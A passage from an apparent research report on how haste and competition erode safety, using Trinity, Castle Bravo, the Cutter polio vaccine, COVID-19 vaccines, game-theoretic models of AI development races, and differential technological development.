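Edward Teller's worry in 1942 that an atomic bomb could ignite the atmosphere was a case of this kind, because he had a mechanism and nobody could test it on a small scale. Air is mostly nitrogen, and nitrogen nuclei release energy if they collide hard enough to react. A bomb might heat the air enough to start these reactions, which would heat the surrounding air in turn and spread the fire around the world. Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* recounts that Hans Bethe, who headed the Manhattan Project's theoretical division, helped examine the idea. According to Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, physicists already knew it was impossible when Enrico Fermi jokingly took bets on it before the first test, code-named Trinity, in July 1945.

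Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the argument at length in Los Alamos report LA-602. The Institute of Physics of the Polish Academy of Sciences dates the report to April 1946, nine months after Trinity, though popular accounts sometimes place it before the test.

For the fire to spread, each newly heated region of air must gain more energy from nuclear reactions than it loses. It loses energy mainly through radiation from hot electrons, which escapes because air is so transparent to it. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller compared the rates of gain and loss at different temperatures and found that the loss was always greater.

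They deliberately exaggerated the danger wherever they were unsure. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei react with each other, so they assumed that each nucleus had an effective target area of two barns (the barn is a unit physicists use for such areas). Measurements of smaller particles hitting nitrogen had found at most about an eighth of a barn. They also assumed that every reaction released as much energy as the most dangerous one. Under these assumptions, the margin of safety narrowed at extreme temperatures, but only bombs far bigger than anyone was planning could have produced them. In a very large mass of hot air, the electrons would also lose energy by colliding with light, which would stop the reaction.

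Yet the three physicists concluded that further work was "highly desirable", because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis. They also warned that a reaction that stopped within a few hundred metres might still contaminate the atmosphere worldwide.

The physicists were right about ignition, so haste caused no failure here. But they tested the bomb before anyone had made the measurements recommended in the later report, though at least some were probably feasible at the time. The policy of exaggeration was sensible, but it protects only against a wrong value for something the physicists had thought of, not against a process they had overlooked. Ord and colleagues make the same criticism of cautious estimates in general.

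### Castle Bravo

Eight years after LA-602, scientists at the same laboratory badly underestimated a nuclear explosion. The Castle Bravo test, at Bikini in the Marshall Islands on 1 March 1954, used a hydrogen bomb with a new kind of fuel. The predicted yield was 6 to 7 megatons and the actual yield was 15, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago*. Fallout spread over 7,000 square miles and irradiated nearby islanders, American servicemen and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died. That May, Marshall Islanders petitioned for an end to the tests. The National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test* includes documents on the decisions to delay the return of the people of Rongelap because their atoll was unsafe.

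The usual explanation is that the designers overlooked a reaction in lithium-7, the more common of the two forms of lithium in the fuel. Like the other form, it can produce tritium, a type of hydrogen that fuels the explosion. One of the first papers to estimate the reaction appeared on the day of the test, and its figure was about a seventh of the modern value. By July, Los Alamos had a nearly correct figure, mostly from existing measurements. If this explanation is right, the test was rushed, and four months of desk work would have prevented the error.

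But Bates and Chadwick (2024) conclude in *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project* that this account is false. Modern computer models at Los Alamos, where they work, show that lithium-7 contributed little to Bravo's yield. They asked colleagues at the rival Livermore laboratory to check, and a separate set of models gave similar results. The paper omits the calculations, but the agreement between the two laboratories makes its conclusion fairly convincing. Bates and Chadwick suspect that the designers may have misjudged how materials behave under extreme conditions, and say that nobody may ever fully understand the real reason.

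We therefore can't say whether a slower programme would have predicted the yield correctly, but haste probably made it harder for the scientists to learn from the mistake. Bates and Chadwick note that weapons development moved so fast that few documents explain how anyone resolved the discrepancy at the time.

Ord and colleagues used the lithium story in 2008 as an example of a model that was too narrow. They seem to have misidentified the flaw, but the case still supports their main point, since experts in a hard science got an important number wrong by a factor of about two when they knew the stakes were high. Some precautions work whatever the cause of the error. If the organisers had kept people out of a much larger area, a bomb twice as powerful as expected would have harmed fewer people.

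### The Cutter polio vaccine

To make Jonas Salk's polio vaccine, manufacturers grew live poliovirus and killed it with formaldehyde. If any virus survived, the vaccine could cause the disease it was supposed to prevent. *Lessons from the Salk Polio Vaccine* (Juskewitch, Tapia and Windebank, 2010) describes how the project went from the key laboratory discoveries to a trial with 1.8 million children within just six years.

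For that trial, in 1954, the organisers required the manufacturer's, Salk's and the government's laboratories each to test the vaccine before use. According to the Public Health Service's *Technical Report on Poliomyelitis Vaccine* (1955), two of the first six lots failed the government's tests and two more failed the manufacturers' own. The organisers delayed the trial by four weeks, then used vaccine from only the two largest producers.

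Researchers announced the trial's success on 12 April 1955. The Public Health Service had planned to act quickly if the trial succeeded. It licensed six manufacturers and released the first lots within a few days. The triple testing had applied only to the trial. Officials now released most lots after reading the manufacturers' records. They had finished their own cell culture tests on about half the lots and monkey tests on only six.

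The records covered only the lots that companies wanted to sell, so officials did not learn how many the companies had discarded. A high number would have been an important warning, because a manufacturer that often finds live virus in its vaccine has an unreliable process and will probably miss some.

Testing the finished vaccine was a poor substitute for a reliable process. Suppose a lot contains one live virus particle per litre, and a laboratory tests 60 millilitres of it. The test has about a 6 percent chance of finding a particle. If three laboratories each test that much, the chance rises to only about 16 percent. In a lot of 100,000 one-millilitre doses, about 100 doses would contain live virus. The Public Health Service later concluded that repeating the companies' tests added little safety and put more emphasis on checks during production.

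On 25 April 1955, officials received the first report of polio in a child who had been given vaccine from Cutter Laboratories, a California company. By the next day they knew of six cases, and on 27 April they asked Cutter to recall its vaccine. About 409,000 people had already received it. Langmuir, Nathanson and Hall, in *Surveillance of Poliomyelitis in the United States in 1955*, counted 204 cases and 11 deaths. Only 79 of the cases were people who had received the vaccine, while 105 were members of their families and 20 were others in their communities. Nathanson and Langmuir (1963), in *The Cutter Incident*, later attributed more than 250 cases to the vaccine, and *Current and next-generation formulation strategies for inactivated polio vaccines to lower costs* gives 220,000 infections, 164 people paralysed and 10 deaths.

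Most of the vaccinated people who fell ill did so 4 to 14 days after the injection, so some epidemiologists could predict 100 cases or more when only six had been reported. A slower rollout would have exposed fewer children during those days, although the warning might also have come later, because it took several cases to arouse suspicion. Fortunately, the virus did not spread far beyond the families. With a more contagious virus and no existing immunity, the recall might have come too late to stop the spread.

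Cutter was not obviously careless. In *The Cutter Incident*, a review of Paul Offit's book on the incident, Treanor (2006) notes that the company followed the official guidelines and that a jury found it liable but not negligent. Treanor lists several causes that acted together: manufacturers did not fully understand how formaldehyde killed the virus, the tests were insensitive, one of the strains was unusually virulent, and a change to glass filters had unforeseen consequences.

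Some of this knowledge would have been missing however slowly the work had gone. The Public Health Service admitted after the incident that it still didn't know how long to watch a cell culture before declaring it free of virus. But the companies knew which lots they had discarded, and the lots that failed in early 1954 had already shown that live virus could survive the formaldehyde. Investigators identified the main weaknesses in about five weeks, although it helped that they knew something had gone wrong. Haste was therefore a good part of the cause. A pause to examine the discarded lots would probably have revealed the danger, but it would also have left children unprotected for longer as the summer polio season approached.

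### How the COVID-19 vaccines saved time

The developers of the COVID-19 vaccines went faster still. *The immunology of SARS-CoV-2 infections and vaccines* describes how scientists at Moderna and the US National Institutes of Health settled on a design two days after China shared the virus's genome. They injected the first volunteer 63 days later. Companies usually take more than ten years to develop a vaccine, but several had a COVID-19 vaccine approved within about a year.

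Much of the time saved came from doing steps at the same time. Suppose a vaccine's trials take a year and its factory takes a year to build. If the company builds the factory during the trials instead of waiting for the results, it can deliver its first doses after one year rather than two. If the factory costs $500 million and the vaccine has an 80 percent chance of failing, starting early wastes $400 million on average, which is a large loss for a company, but an unused factory doesn't hurt anyone.

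The US government took over much of this financial risk through Operation Warp Speed. Companies began large-scale manufacturing while tests were still under way, according to *Maintaining Warp Speed*. *SARS-CoV-2 vaccines* reports that the government committed more than $18 billion before the trials ended, and that the vaccines went through the same steps as any other. *Advance Market Commitments and Their Role in Public Innovation* puts the total purchase orders at $29.2 billion. Developers also benefited from earlier work on vaccine platforms, which are general methods that they can adapt to a new disease. *From COVID-19 research to vaccine application* counts this earlier work as a separate way to save time.

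*SARS-CoV-2 (COVID-19) Vaccine Development and Production* objected at the time that vaccine developers were skipping or shortening steps, that they were testing on animals and people in parallel, and that nobody had produced a successful vaccine with the messenger RNA method. The objection about animals is fair, because parallel testing exposes the first volunteers to risk before the animal results can reveal a danger. But these volunteers were few, and the companies still had to complete large human trials before the public received the vaccine. Those trials gave regulators more data on efficacy than they usually get, according to *The quest for more effective vaccine markets*.

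Money could not make every check faster, and even large trials miss rare harms. If 20,000 people receive a vaccine and none has a particular reaction, the true rate could still be as high as about one in 6,700. The rare blood clots that followed the AstraZeneca and Johnson & Johnson vaccines were discovered only after millions of people had received them. Regulators could then restrict the vaccines.

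Money does not explain the difference between 1955 and 2020, because the polio programme also bought vaccine at financial risk. In August 1954, months before anyone knew the trial's results, the charity behind the trial ordered up to 27 million cubic centimetres of vaccine to keep manufacturers in production. These early orders harmed nobody. The damage came from releasing vaccine with less testing than the trial vaccine had received, and from manufacturers whose product had not been part of the trial.

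Parallel work is therefore safe as long as every result that could stop the release arrives before it. A test that finishes after people have acted on the decision cannot inform that decision, even if the developers describe the test as running in parallel.

### Technologies without a small-scale test

This way of saving time works only if developers can make their mistakes on a small scale first. If a vaccine harms a volunteer in an early trial, they can stop before it harms anyone else. Physicists had no small-scale way to test whether a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere, so the first nuclear test carried the full risk, and more money would not have made a smaller trial possible.

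The Manhattan Project physicists could have tested parts of their argument that a nuclear explosion would not ignite the atmosphere, such as how readily nitrogen nuclei react. But partial tests don't reproduce all the conditions people will face. Castle Bravo's designers had years of experience with smaller explosions, and they still misjudged how a new fuel would behave at a larger scale. The polio vaccine passed its trial, but some mass-produced batches contained live virus.

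Sometimes a similar experiment has already happened in nature. High-energy particles from space have struck the Moon and the stars for billions of years without destroying them, often with more energy than a collider can produce. This is the main reason to think colliders are safe. In 2005, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed a gap in the argument. If such collisions did destroy planets, any surviving observers would be on a planet that had escaped, so our own survival is weak evidence of safety. They repaired the argument and put the risk below one in a trillion per year. Ord and colleagues point out that the RHIC had by then been running for five years on the basis of the flawed argument.

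Developers can also look for a second safety argument that doesn't depend on the first. Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano did this for the Large Hadron Collider in 2008. They argued that any black hole it made would evaporate almost at once. If it didn't, they argued, it would probably carry an electric charge, in which case the Earth would already have stopped many similar black holes made by cosmic rays without being destroyed. In case that was wrong too, they showed that black holes able to consume the Earth quickly would also have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

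The value of a second argument depends on how independent it is of the first. If each argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed and the flaws are unrelated, both will be flawed only one time in a million. Using the earlier guess of a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe when the arguments are flawed, the second argument reduces the danger from flaws from one in a million to one in a billion. But if the second argument has a one in ten chance of being flawed whenever the first is, the danger falls only to one in ten million.

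A developer can speed up this kind of work by paying several teams to examine the same danger at once. Ord and colleagues suggest assigning one team to argue that the technology is dangerous while another tries to assess it neutrally. But hiring more teams does little good if they all rely on the same mistaken theory. Someone first has to discover the mistake, and nobody can predict how long that will take.

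## How competition leads developers to neglect safety

Developers can work quickly without racing. The publicly funded protein laboratories had little reason to race, yet they were fast and careful. Conversely, two rivals may spend twenty years on a hard problem and then skip the final tests because each fears that the other is close to finishing. People can also be careless without a rival. In May 1946, nine months after the war ended, the Los Alamos physicist Louis Slotin was using a screwdriver to hold apart two halves of a metal shell around a plutonium core. The screwdriver slipped, and the radiation killed him nine days later.

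Competition adds a motive for carelessness, because a developer who spends time or money on safety may lose to one who doesn't. Scientists racing to publish first feel the same pressure, but the loser misses out on some citations, and other people can correct the winner's work. When the technology could cause a catastrophe, the winner's mistake may kill the losers, but even this danger often doesn't make everyone more careful.

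### A race in which safety costs speed

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman present the best-known model of such a race in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). They designed it for AI, but it fits any technology that gives a large advantage to whoever gets it first.

In one model of this competition, several teams try to be the first to build a technology. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, builds the technology first, so taking precautions lowers a team's chance of winning. Only the winner's safety level affects the outcome, which is success with probability s and disaster with probability 1 − s.

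The number μ measures how much capability matters relative to risk-taking. If μ is 10, an able team can usually win while taking every precaution, but at 0.1, a team that drops its precautions will beat any team that keeps them all.

Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards other teams. A team with e = 0 doesn't mind who wins, while a team with e = 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

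Suppose that nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. All n teams then choose the same safety level. If one team lowers its level by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it, because the winner's project succeeds with probability s and a success is worth e more to a team if it is its own. The gain is therefore εse/μ. But the team had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case the cut makes a disaster more likely by ε, which costs it ε/n on average. Gain and loss balance when:

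s = μ / (e × n)

If the formula gives more than 1, the teams take every precaution. With five teams, an enmity of 1 and μ = 2, each team chooses a safety level of 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60 percent. Halving the enmity lowers that chance to 20 percent, because the teams then have less to gain from beating each other. Cutting the number of teams to two instead lowers it to zero. The number of teams matters because a team with many rivals will probably lose, so its carelessness seldom hurts it, yet it gains as much advantage from cutting a precaution as it would with few rivals.

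Since all the teams cut precautions by the same amount, they finish in the same order as if everyone had taken full precautions, but together they accept a 60 percent chance of disaster. The model doesn't include calendar time, so the neglect would be the same whether the race took two years or thirty.

### What the teams know about each other

If each team instead knows its own capability but not the others', a weak team takes fewer precautions, because it will probably lose and so has little to fear from its own carelessness. With two teams and an enmity of 1, a team's safety level is half its capability. The more capable team still always wins, but sometimes both teams are weak, and then the winner has taken few precautions.

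If all teams know each other's capabilities, the leader can stay ahead only with a safety level of Δ/e or lower, where Δ is the capability gap between the top two teams and e is the enmity between teams. Suppose the enmity is 1 and the gap is 0.3. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5, the runner-up could win by choosing just under 0.2, and it would prefer the resulting one in five chance of success to losing. The leader therefore drops to 0.3, where the runner-up could not overtake it even with no precautions.

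The formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these chances of disaster when μ = 2:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Teams in this model are always safest when they know no one's capability, including their own, but the other patterns have exceptions. When capability matters little and enmity is low, teams are safer knowing everyone's capability than knowing only their own. Adding teams can also reduce the danger. Going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 4.7 to 4.0 percent when each team knows only its own capability, enmity is 0.5 and μ = 4. The chance falls because only weak teams take large risks, and a weak team seldom beats four others.

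An experiment with human players gives some support to the idea that weaker competitors take more risks. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, a 2026 paper, two players chose in each round between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half. The race lasted nine rounds on average, and the player who was ahead at the end won a prize. Falling behind made players more likely to choose unsafe development. But the game favoured that choice, which earned players more in every round whatever the other player did, and nobody's life was at risk.

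### One winner, and safety that slows you down

In the model, one team wins the whole prize. RAND, an American research organisation, has examined when an early lead in artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that can do a wide range of intellectual work at least as well as people) would become lasting economic dominance. On one view, rivals invest and imitate until they catch up. On another, AGI may differ from earlier technologies in ways that let the leader stay ahead permanently. If rivals can catch up, losing the race is less harmful, which corresponds to lower enmity in the model.

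A larger prize for winning can make a catastrophe much more likely. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three companies that each decide how much of their computing power to devote to making AI more capable. In the main scenario, the prize for winning makes up half of what the companies together stand to gain, and the chance of catastrophe is 75 percent. If the prize makes up a quarter, the chance falls to 49 percent.

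Armstrong and his co-authors also assume that every precaution slows a team down. Some do, such as waiting for a test result. Others help a team compete, because developers who understand a system can repair it sooner and customers avoid products that keep failing. But customers reward protection against failures they have seen, and a precaution against a disaster that has never happened earns its developer very little. The assumption is therefore most accurate for precautions against unprecedented catastrophes, which matter most in this report.

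A developer with more money may be able to buy both speed and safety. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide their resources between the two. If more firms share a fixed pool of resources, more of the pool goes to speed, and AGI is more dangerous when it arrives. In the model, giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but whether it makes AGI more dangerous depends on the number of firms. According to UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three authors work, extra resources can make AGI safer when there are few competitors, even though it arrives sooner.

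Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that a first-mover advantage can lead firms to deploy AI too early, especially if their systems are similar. But a firm may also wait in order to learn from its rivals' experiments, which is sensible if it can survive a rival's failed experiment.

### Why firms race towards a result they expect to be bad

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that above a critical number of firms, all of them keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda's explanation is that a firm suffers the catastrophe whether or not it took part, so it may as well take part and hope to win.

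Suppose a technology would be worth 10 to the company that builds it first, a catastrophe would cost every company 20, and the chance of catastrophe is 40 percent whoever builds it. For a company with no rival, building it is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2, so the company does better by not building it. But if a rival is certain to build it, staying out is worth −8, while joining the race with an even chance of winning is worth 0.6 × 5 − 8 = −5. If each company expects the other to build it, both join, although each would have had zero if neither did.

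*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, a 2025 paper, reaches the stronger conclusion that the players race however large the catastrophe is. Winner and loser suffer the same catastrophe, so its size does not affect whether joining the race is better than staying out. In the example, if the harm from a catastrophe rises from 20 to 2,000, staying out is worth −800 and joining −797, so joining is still better by 3.

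This works only if a company's decision has no effect on whether the catastrophe happens. If there is a one in ten chance that the rival would stop too, staying out is worth −720, which is much better than −797. With the original loss of 20, the same chance isn't enough to keep the company out. A very large catastrophe therefore gives developers a strong reason to hold back if doing so has some influence on others, and it is important to know how much influence it has.

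### When rivals can respond

Armstrong and his co-authors let each team choose its safety level only once, but real developers watch each other for years and can change course. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can each change speed at any time, from a complete pause to a full speed of 1. Safety knowledge advances at a constant rate g, which is less than 1. There is no danger while both firms stay within what safety knowledge covers. Once either firm goes beyond it, a disaster that would end both firms' profits can happen at any moment, and the hazard rate may rise as the gap widens. A firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at a smaller rate β.

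If both firms race instead of keeping pace with safety knowledge, their profits grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β). When the hazard of an all-out race is smaller than this, racing is better even for the two firms jointly, and they race. A firm that slows down while its rival races forever gives up (1 − g)α of growth. When the hazard is larger than (1 − g)α, a firm does better by slowing down whatever its rival does, so the race cannot last forever.

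Between those two values either outcome is possible. With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the limits are 0.5 and 1, and Fudenberg and Koh work through a case with a hazard of 0.9. If the rival will never slow down, the leader gets 0.340 per unit of its starting profit by slowing down and 0.345 by racing, so it races. If the rival would slow down in return, the leader does better by slowing down. Each firm wants to do what the other does, so this is not a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which the selfish choice is better whatever the other player does. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* also rejects that comparison for AI, although it quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who in 2024 called hopes for an international treaty on AI safety fanciful.

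So greater danger makes restraint easier to sustain in this model, provided the firms agree on how great the danger is. If one firm thinks the hazard is 0.3 and the other thinks it is 0.9, the first will race and the second will probably follow. The firms also count only their own lost profits, so they could race even when the hazard is far too high for everyone else.

Secrecy makes mutual restraint harder to maintain. If a firm can hide its progress for a while, it can build a larger lead before its rival responds, so it is more tempted to cheat. In the middle range of hazard, mutual restraint lasts only if the rival would respond soon enough.

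*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) presents a related model, in which a firm that stops can never restart. The paper begins with remarks made at Davos in January 2026. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, agreed but doubted that anyone could enforce it. The model supports both the case for a joint pause and the doubt about achieving one. If news that a rival has stopped travels too slowly, the firms can end up racing until disaster is certain. If each firm strongly suspects that the other would never stop, they always race to that point. Faster news usually helps, but at moderate levels of trust it can make things worse before it makes them better, because each firm loses little by waiting for the other to stop first.

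Armstrong and his co-authors found that a race becomes more dangerous when teams learn how close it is, but the teams in their model can't respond to each other. Fudenberg and Koh found that secrecy makes a race more dangerous. In their models, a firm can learn whether its rival has slowed down and slow down in return. Publishing the abilities of a company's newest system shows rivals both how close the race is and whether the company has slowed down, so these models don't settle whether companies should publish them.

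Gan tries to estimate how much of the danger comes from rivalry. In the main scenario, three racing companies take 18 months to go from AI that automates the engineering of new AI systems to AI that surpasses human scientists. If they followed a common rule that maximised their joint payoff, they would take 69 months, and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 percent to about 6 percent. Removing only the contest for first place closes over 90 percent of that gap. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent, removing the contest closes 69 percent of the gap. Both figures are lower if other incentives are removed first.

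The 18 months and the 75 percent come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan set the strength of the contest so that the companies would race at that speed, so these figures are not forecasts. The comparison between policies is more useful. When one company slows down alone, its rivals slow down only partly, so slowing down alone achieves much less than a common rule. If all the companies published their discoveries immediately, none could get ahead and they would slow to the coordinated pace. Gan points out that real companies publish late and hold some research back, and that foreign rivals can read what they publish.

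### The race for the atomic bomb

Governments may race for security rather than profit. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, a 2026 article, argues that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable. The Manhattan Project began with a similar fear. Chemists in Berlin had discovered nuclear fission in December 1938, and Germany had first-rate physicists and, after 1940, controlled a Norwegian plant that made heavy water for reactors. It would have been reckless to assume that nobody there was working on a bomb.

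But Germany never came close to building a bomb. In 1942 the German army concluded that a bomb would not come in time to affect the war and handed the research to a civilian council. The programme remained a small effort to build a reactor and never achieved a self-sustaining chain reaction. That summer, the United States gave its own project to the army. The Germans had therefore given up on a wartime bomb for nearly all of the large-scale American effort.

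In November 1944 American investigators read captured papers in Strasbourg and concluded that Germany had no bomb and would not soon have one. Work at Los Alamos continued, and Oppenheimer later testified that the laboratory never worked harder to speed things up than after Germany surrendered in May 1945. By then the US government meant to use the bomb against Japan, and some officials were thinking about the Soviet Union. The project's meteorologist had preferred later dates for the first test, but it took place on 16 July so that President Truman would have the result during his conference with Stalin at Potsdam. Fallout reached ranches whose residents had received no warning.

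In the model of Armstrong and his co-authors, a leader who knows that it is far ahead takes every precaution. The Americans had such a lead over Germany for years without knowing it, so more information about their rival might have made the race safer. Yet when they learned of their lead, they didn't slow down. The project started out of fear of Germany, but by 1945 other motives were enough to keep it going at full speed.

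Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, joined the British team at Los Alamos because he believed that only an Allied atomic bomb could deter Hitler from using one. He left around the end of 1944, after James Chadwick, who led the team, told him that the Germans had abandoned their project. Historians usually describe him as the only scientist who quit on moral grounds before the bomb was used. In a 1985 essay for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, he recalled that most of those who stayed wanted to see whether the theory would work. Others hoped that the bomb would save American lives in the war with Japan, and some worried about their careers.

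Rotblat's departure shows that at least one scientist heard the news about Germany in time to act on it. His resignation did nothing to slow the project. His leaving is weak evidence about his colleagues' original motives, since people can join for one reason and stay for another. It also reveals little about safety, because he objected to the bomb's purpose rather than to the laboratory's precautions. His own motives may have been mixed, as his wife was missing in Poland and he wanted to find her.

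### The argument for a careful leader

Some developers say they race because a careful leader is safer than a careless one. Anthropic, an American AI company, has written this reasoning into its safety rules. In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, it committed to pausing the training of more powerful systems if its safeguards weren't ready. It dropped that promise in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Anthropic now ties a pause to both a significant lead over its competitors and a serious risk of catastrophe.

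In its new policy, Anthropic gives competition as the reason. It argues that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. The company separates what it will do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It also commits to publishing its safety goals and regular reports on the risks of its systems.

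This closely resembles the case in which everyone knows everyone's capability, where the leader's safety level depends on the size of its lead. It has the same weakness. Two companies that are level with each other could both adopt the policy, and neither would have to pause, although a close race is when the pressure to cut corners is greatest. A pause also uses up the lead that justified it. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, cites an estimate by the AI Futures Project that the leading country is four to eight months ahead of its closest rival, which would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped. The lead of one company over another in the same country may well be shorter. (Competition doesn't rule out every pause, and AI companies did suspend some of their work later in 2026.)

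A careful developer can still make a catastrophe less likely by competing to lead. Suppose a careless developer working alone has a 30 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, and a more careful developer joins. The careful developer's risk would be 10 percent without a rival, but competition raises it to 20 percent and the careless developer's to 40 percent. If each is equally likely to win, the overall chance of catastrophe is still 30 percent. The careful developer reduces the danger only if it wins more than half the time or improves the other's behaviour, for example by sharing its safety research.

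Every competitor can argue that it should develop the technology first because it is more careful than its rivals, and each may believe it. If three companies all say that they are the most careful, at least two are wrong, and outsiders have no easy way to tell which. The makers of the atomic bomb had a better case than most, since few people would have preferred Hitler to have it first, but even they overestimated how close he was to building one. A company that relies on this argument should therefore show that its rivals are close behind, that they are more careless, and that its own presence doesn't make them more so.

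A promise to pause if competitors also pause is harder to misuse, because a company that made it insincerely would have to stop or break its word as soon as the others agreed. Such a promise also suits companies' own interests. UChicago Harris reports Bueno de Mesquita's view that firms may ask for common rules partly because the rules relieve them of the pressure to sacrifice safety. A company that races hard can therefore be sincere in calling for regulation, though no one can tell from its behaviour alone whether it is.

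## What extra time can buy

A delay helps if people use it to build protection, such as a vaccine or a safer design, or to learn something that changes whether or how they launch the technology. If developers stopped for ten years and nobody used the time, they would restart with the same technology and the same faults, in a world no better prepared for them.

### Why the order of arrival matters

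Differential technological development, Bostrom's proposal to slow dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones, is mostly about the order in which technologies arrive. In 2002 Bostrom wanted defences against destructive nanotechnology to be in place before many independent powers could build it, because a secret that many people share is very hard to contain. For biology, he wanted to promote vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective gear, sensors and diagnostic tests, and to delay biological weapons for as long as possible.

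Suppose a threat arrives in year 10 and a perfect defence against it arrives in year 15. In between, there is a 2 percent chance each year that someone uses the threat to cause a catastrophe.

| Change | Threat arrives | Defence arrives | Years exposed | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Year 10 | Year 15 | 5 | 9.6% |
| Everything at half speed | Year 20 | Year 30 | 10 | 18.3% |
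| Everything at double speed | Year 5 | Year 7.5 | 2.5 | 4.9% |
| Threat delayed by five years | Year 15 | Year 15 | 0 | 0% |
| Defence five years sooner | Year 10 | Year 10 | 0 | 0% |

Slowing everything down makes this world more dangerous, because it lengthens the gap between the threat and the defence. Delaying only the threat, or speeding up only the defence, removes the danger with a much smaller change. Bostrom used the same reasoning in 2002 when he claimed that an early superintelligence would help with nanotechnology by shortening the period without a defence. In *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (2024), the physicist Michael Nielsen replies that this is far from obvious, because a superintelligence might help attackers more than defenders and so lengthen the gap.

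*Differential technological development*, an introduction to the idea on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes a related argument by the AI researcher Paul Christiano. If someone had magically replaced the world of 1800 with the world of 1900, people in the nineteenth century would have had better lives, but in the long run the same things would have happened a hundred years sooner. On this view, speeding up all technology affects the distant future much less than changing which technologies come first. The argument holds only if humanity would have survived the extra century anyway.

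*Differential Technology Development* (Sandbrink et al., 2022) develops the idea into a principle for governments, which usually assess each technology separately. It describes three kinds of technology that officials could favour. Safety technologies, such as a lock on a weapon, change the dangerous technology itself. Defensive technologies, such as vaccines, limit the harm without changing its source. Substitutes, such as solar power in place of coal, provide a similar benefit with less risk. Substitutes also partly answer Bostrom's worry that nobody can stop a technology with large commercial value, because they reduce that value.

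Some defences work fully only if they are in place before a technology spreads. Companies that make DNA to order commonly compare each order with the genomes of dangerous pathogens and investigate suspicious ones. Benchtop synthesisers let laboratories make their own DNA without going through those companies, so the screening has to be built into the machine. Suppose that manufacturers sell 1,000 powerful synthesisers a year and that each lasts ten years. If they build in screening from the start, every machine will have it. If a law requires screening only after five years, 5,000 machines without it will already be in use, and the world will remain exposed until the last of them wears out ten years later.

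In this example, holding back sales for five years until the screening was ready would have prevented fifteen years of exposure. The same delay would help less if the defence were a vaccine, because a vaccine protects whoever receives it even if it comes late.

### A lever that slows everything

To delay one dangerous technology, somebody has to identify it and have the power to hold it back. In chapter 14 of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom instead imagined a lever that changes the pace of all large-scale development, including technology, political structures and culture, but not of daily life. If someone used it to slow development, people would still work, argue and raise children as quickly as before, but they would see fewer fundamental changes in a lifetime.

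Like any delay, the slow setting increases the total state risk and doesn't by itself change step risks. It therefore helps only if it leaves people better prepared for the dangerous steps. Suppose the lever halves the pace of development, so a dangerous transition that was 20 years away is now 40 years away. A safety researcher who thinks at her usual speed has twice as long to prepare for it. But if her work depends on new instruments or better political institutions, the lever slows those too, and she may be no better prepared when the transition comes. Bostrom concluded that the pace of development matters mainly because it affects how well prepared humanity is for the most dangerous steps.

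He allowed an exception if some future step were certain to destroy humanity, because a slower pace would at least let more generations live first. But he thought it too pessimistic to be that sure.

*State vs. step risk*, an Effective Altruism Forum entry, suggests that most existential risk probably comes from transitions, since most of it comes from human activity. That inference is shaky because people also created the risk of nuclear war, which accumulates year by year.

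*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) compares how much delaying superintelligence would reduce the risk from AI with how much it would add to the risk from other dangers. McAleese guessed that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50 percent chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each year of safety research would lower that chance by about one percentage point. Natural dangers such as asteroids and supervolcanoes add only about 0.0001 points a year, based on an estimate of 1 in 10,000 per century. If these were the only other dangers, a year's delay would reduce the risk from AI by about 10,000 times as much as it increased the risk from natural dangers. Human-made dangers are larger, and McAleese says that humanity should hurry if they add more than about one point a year.

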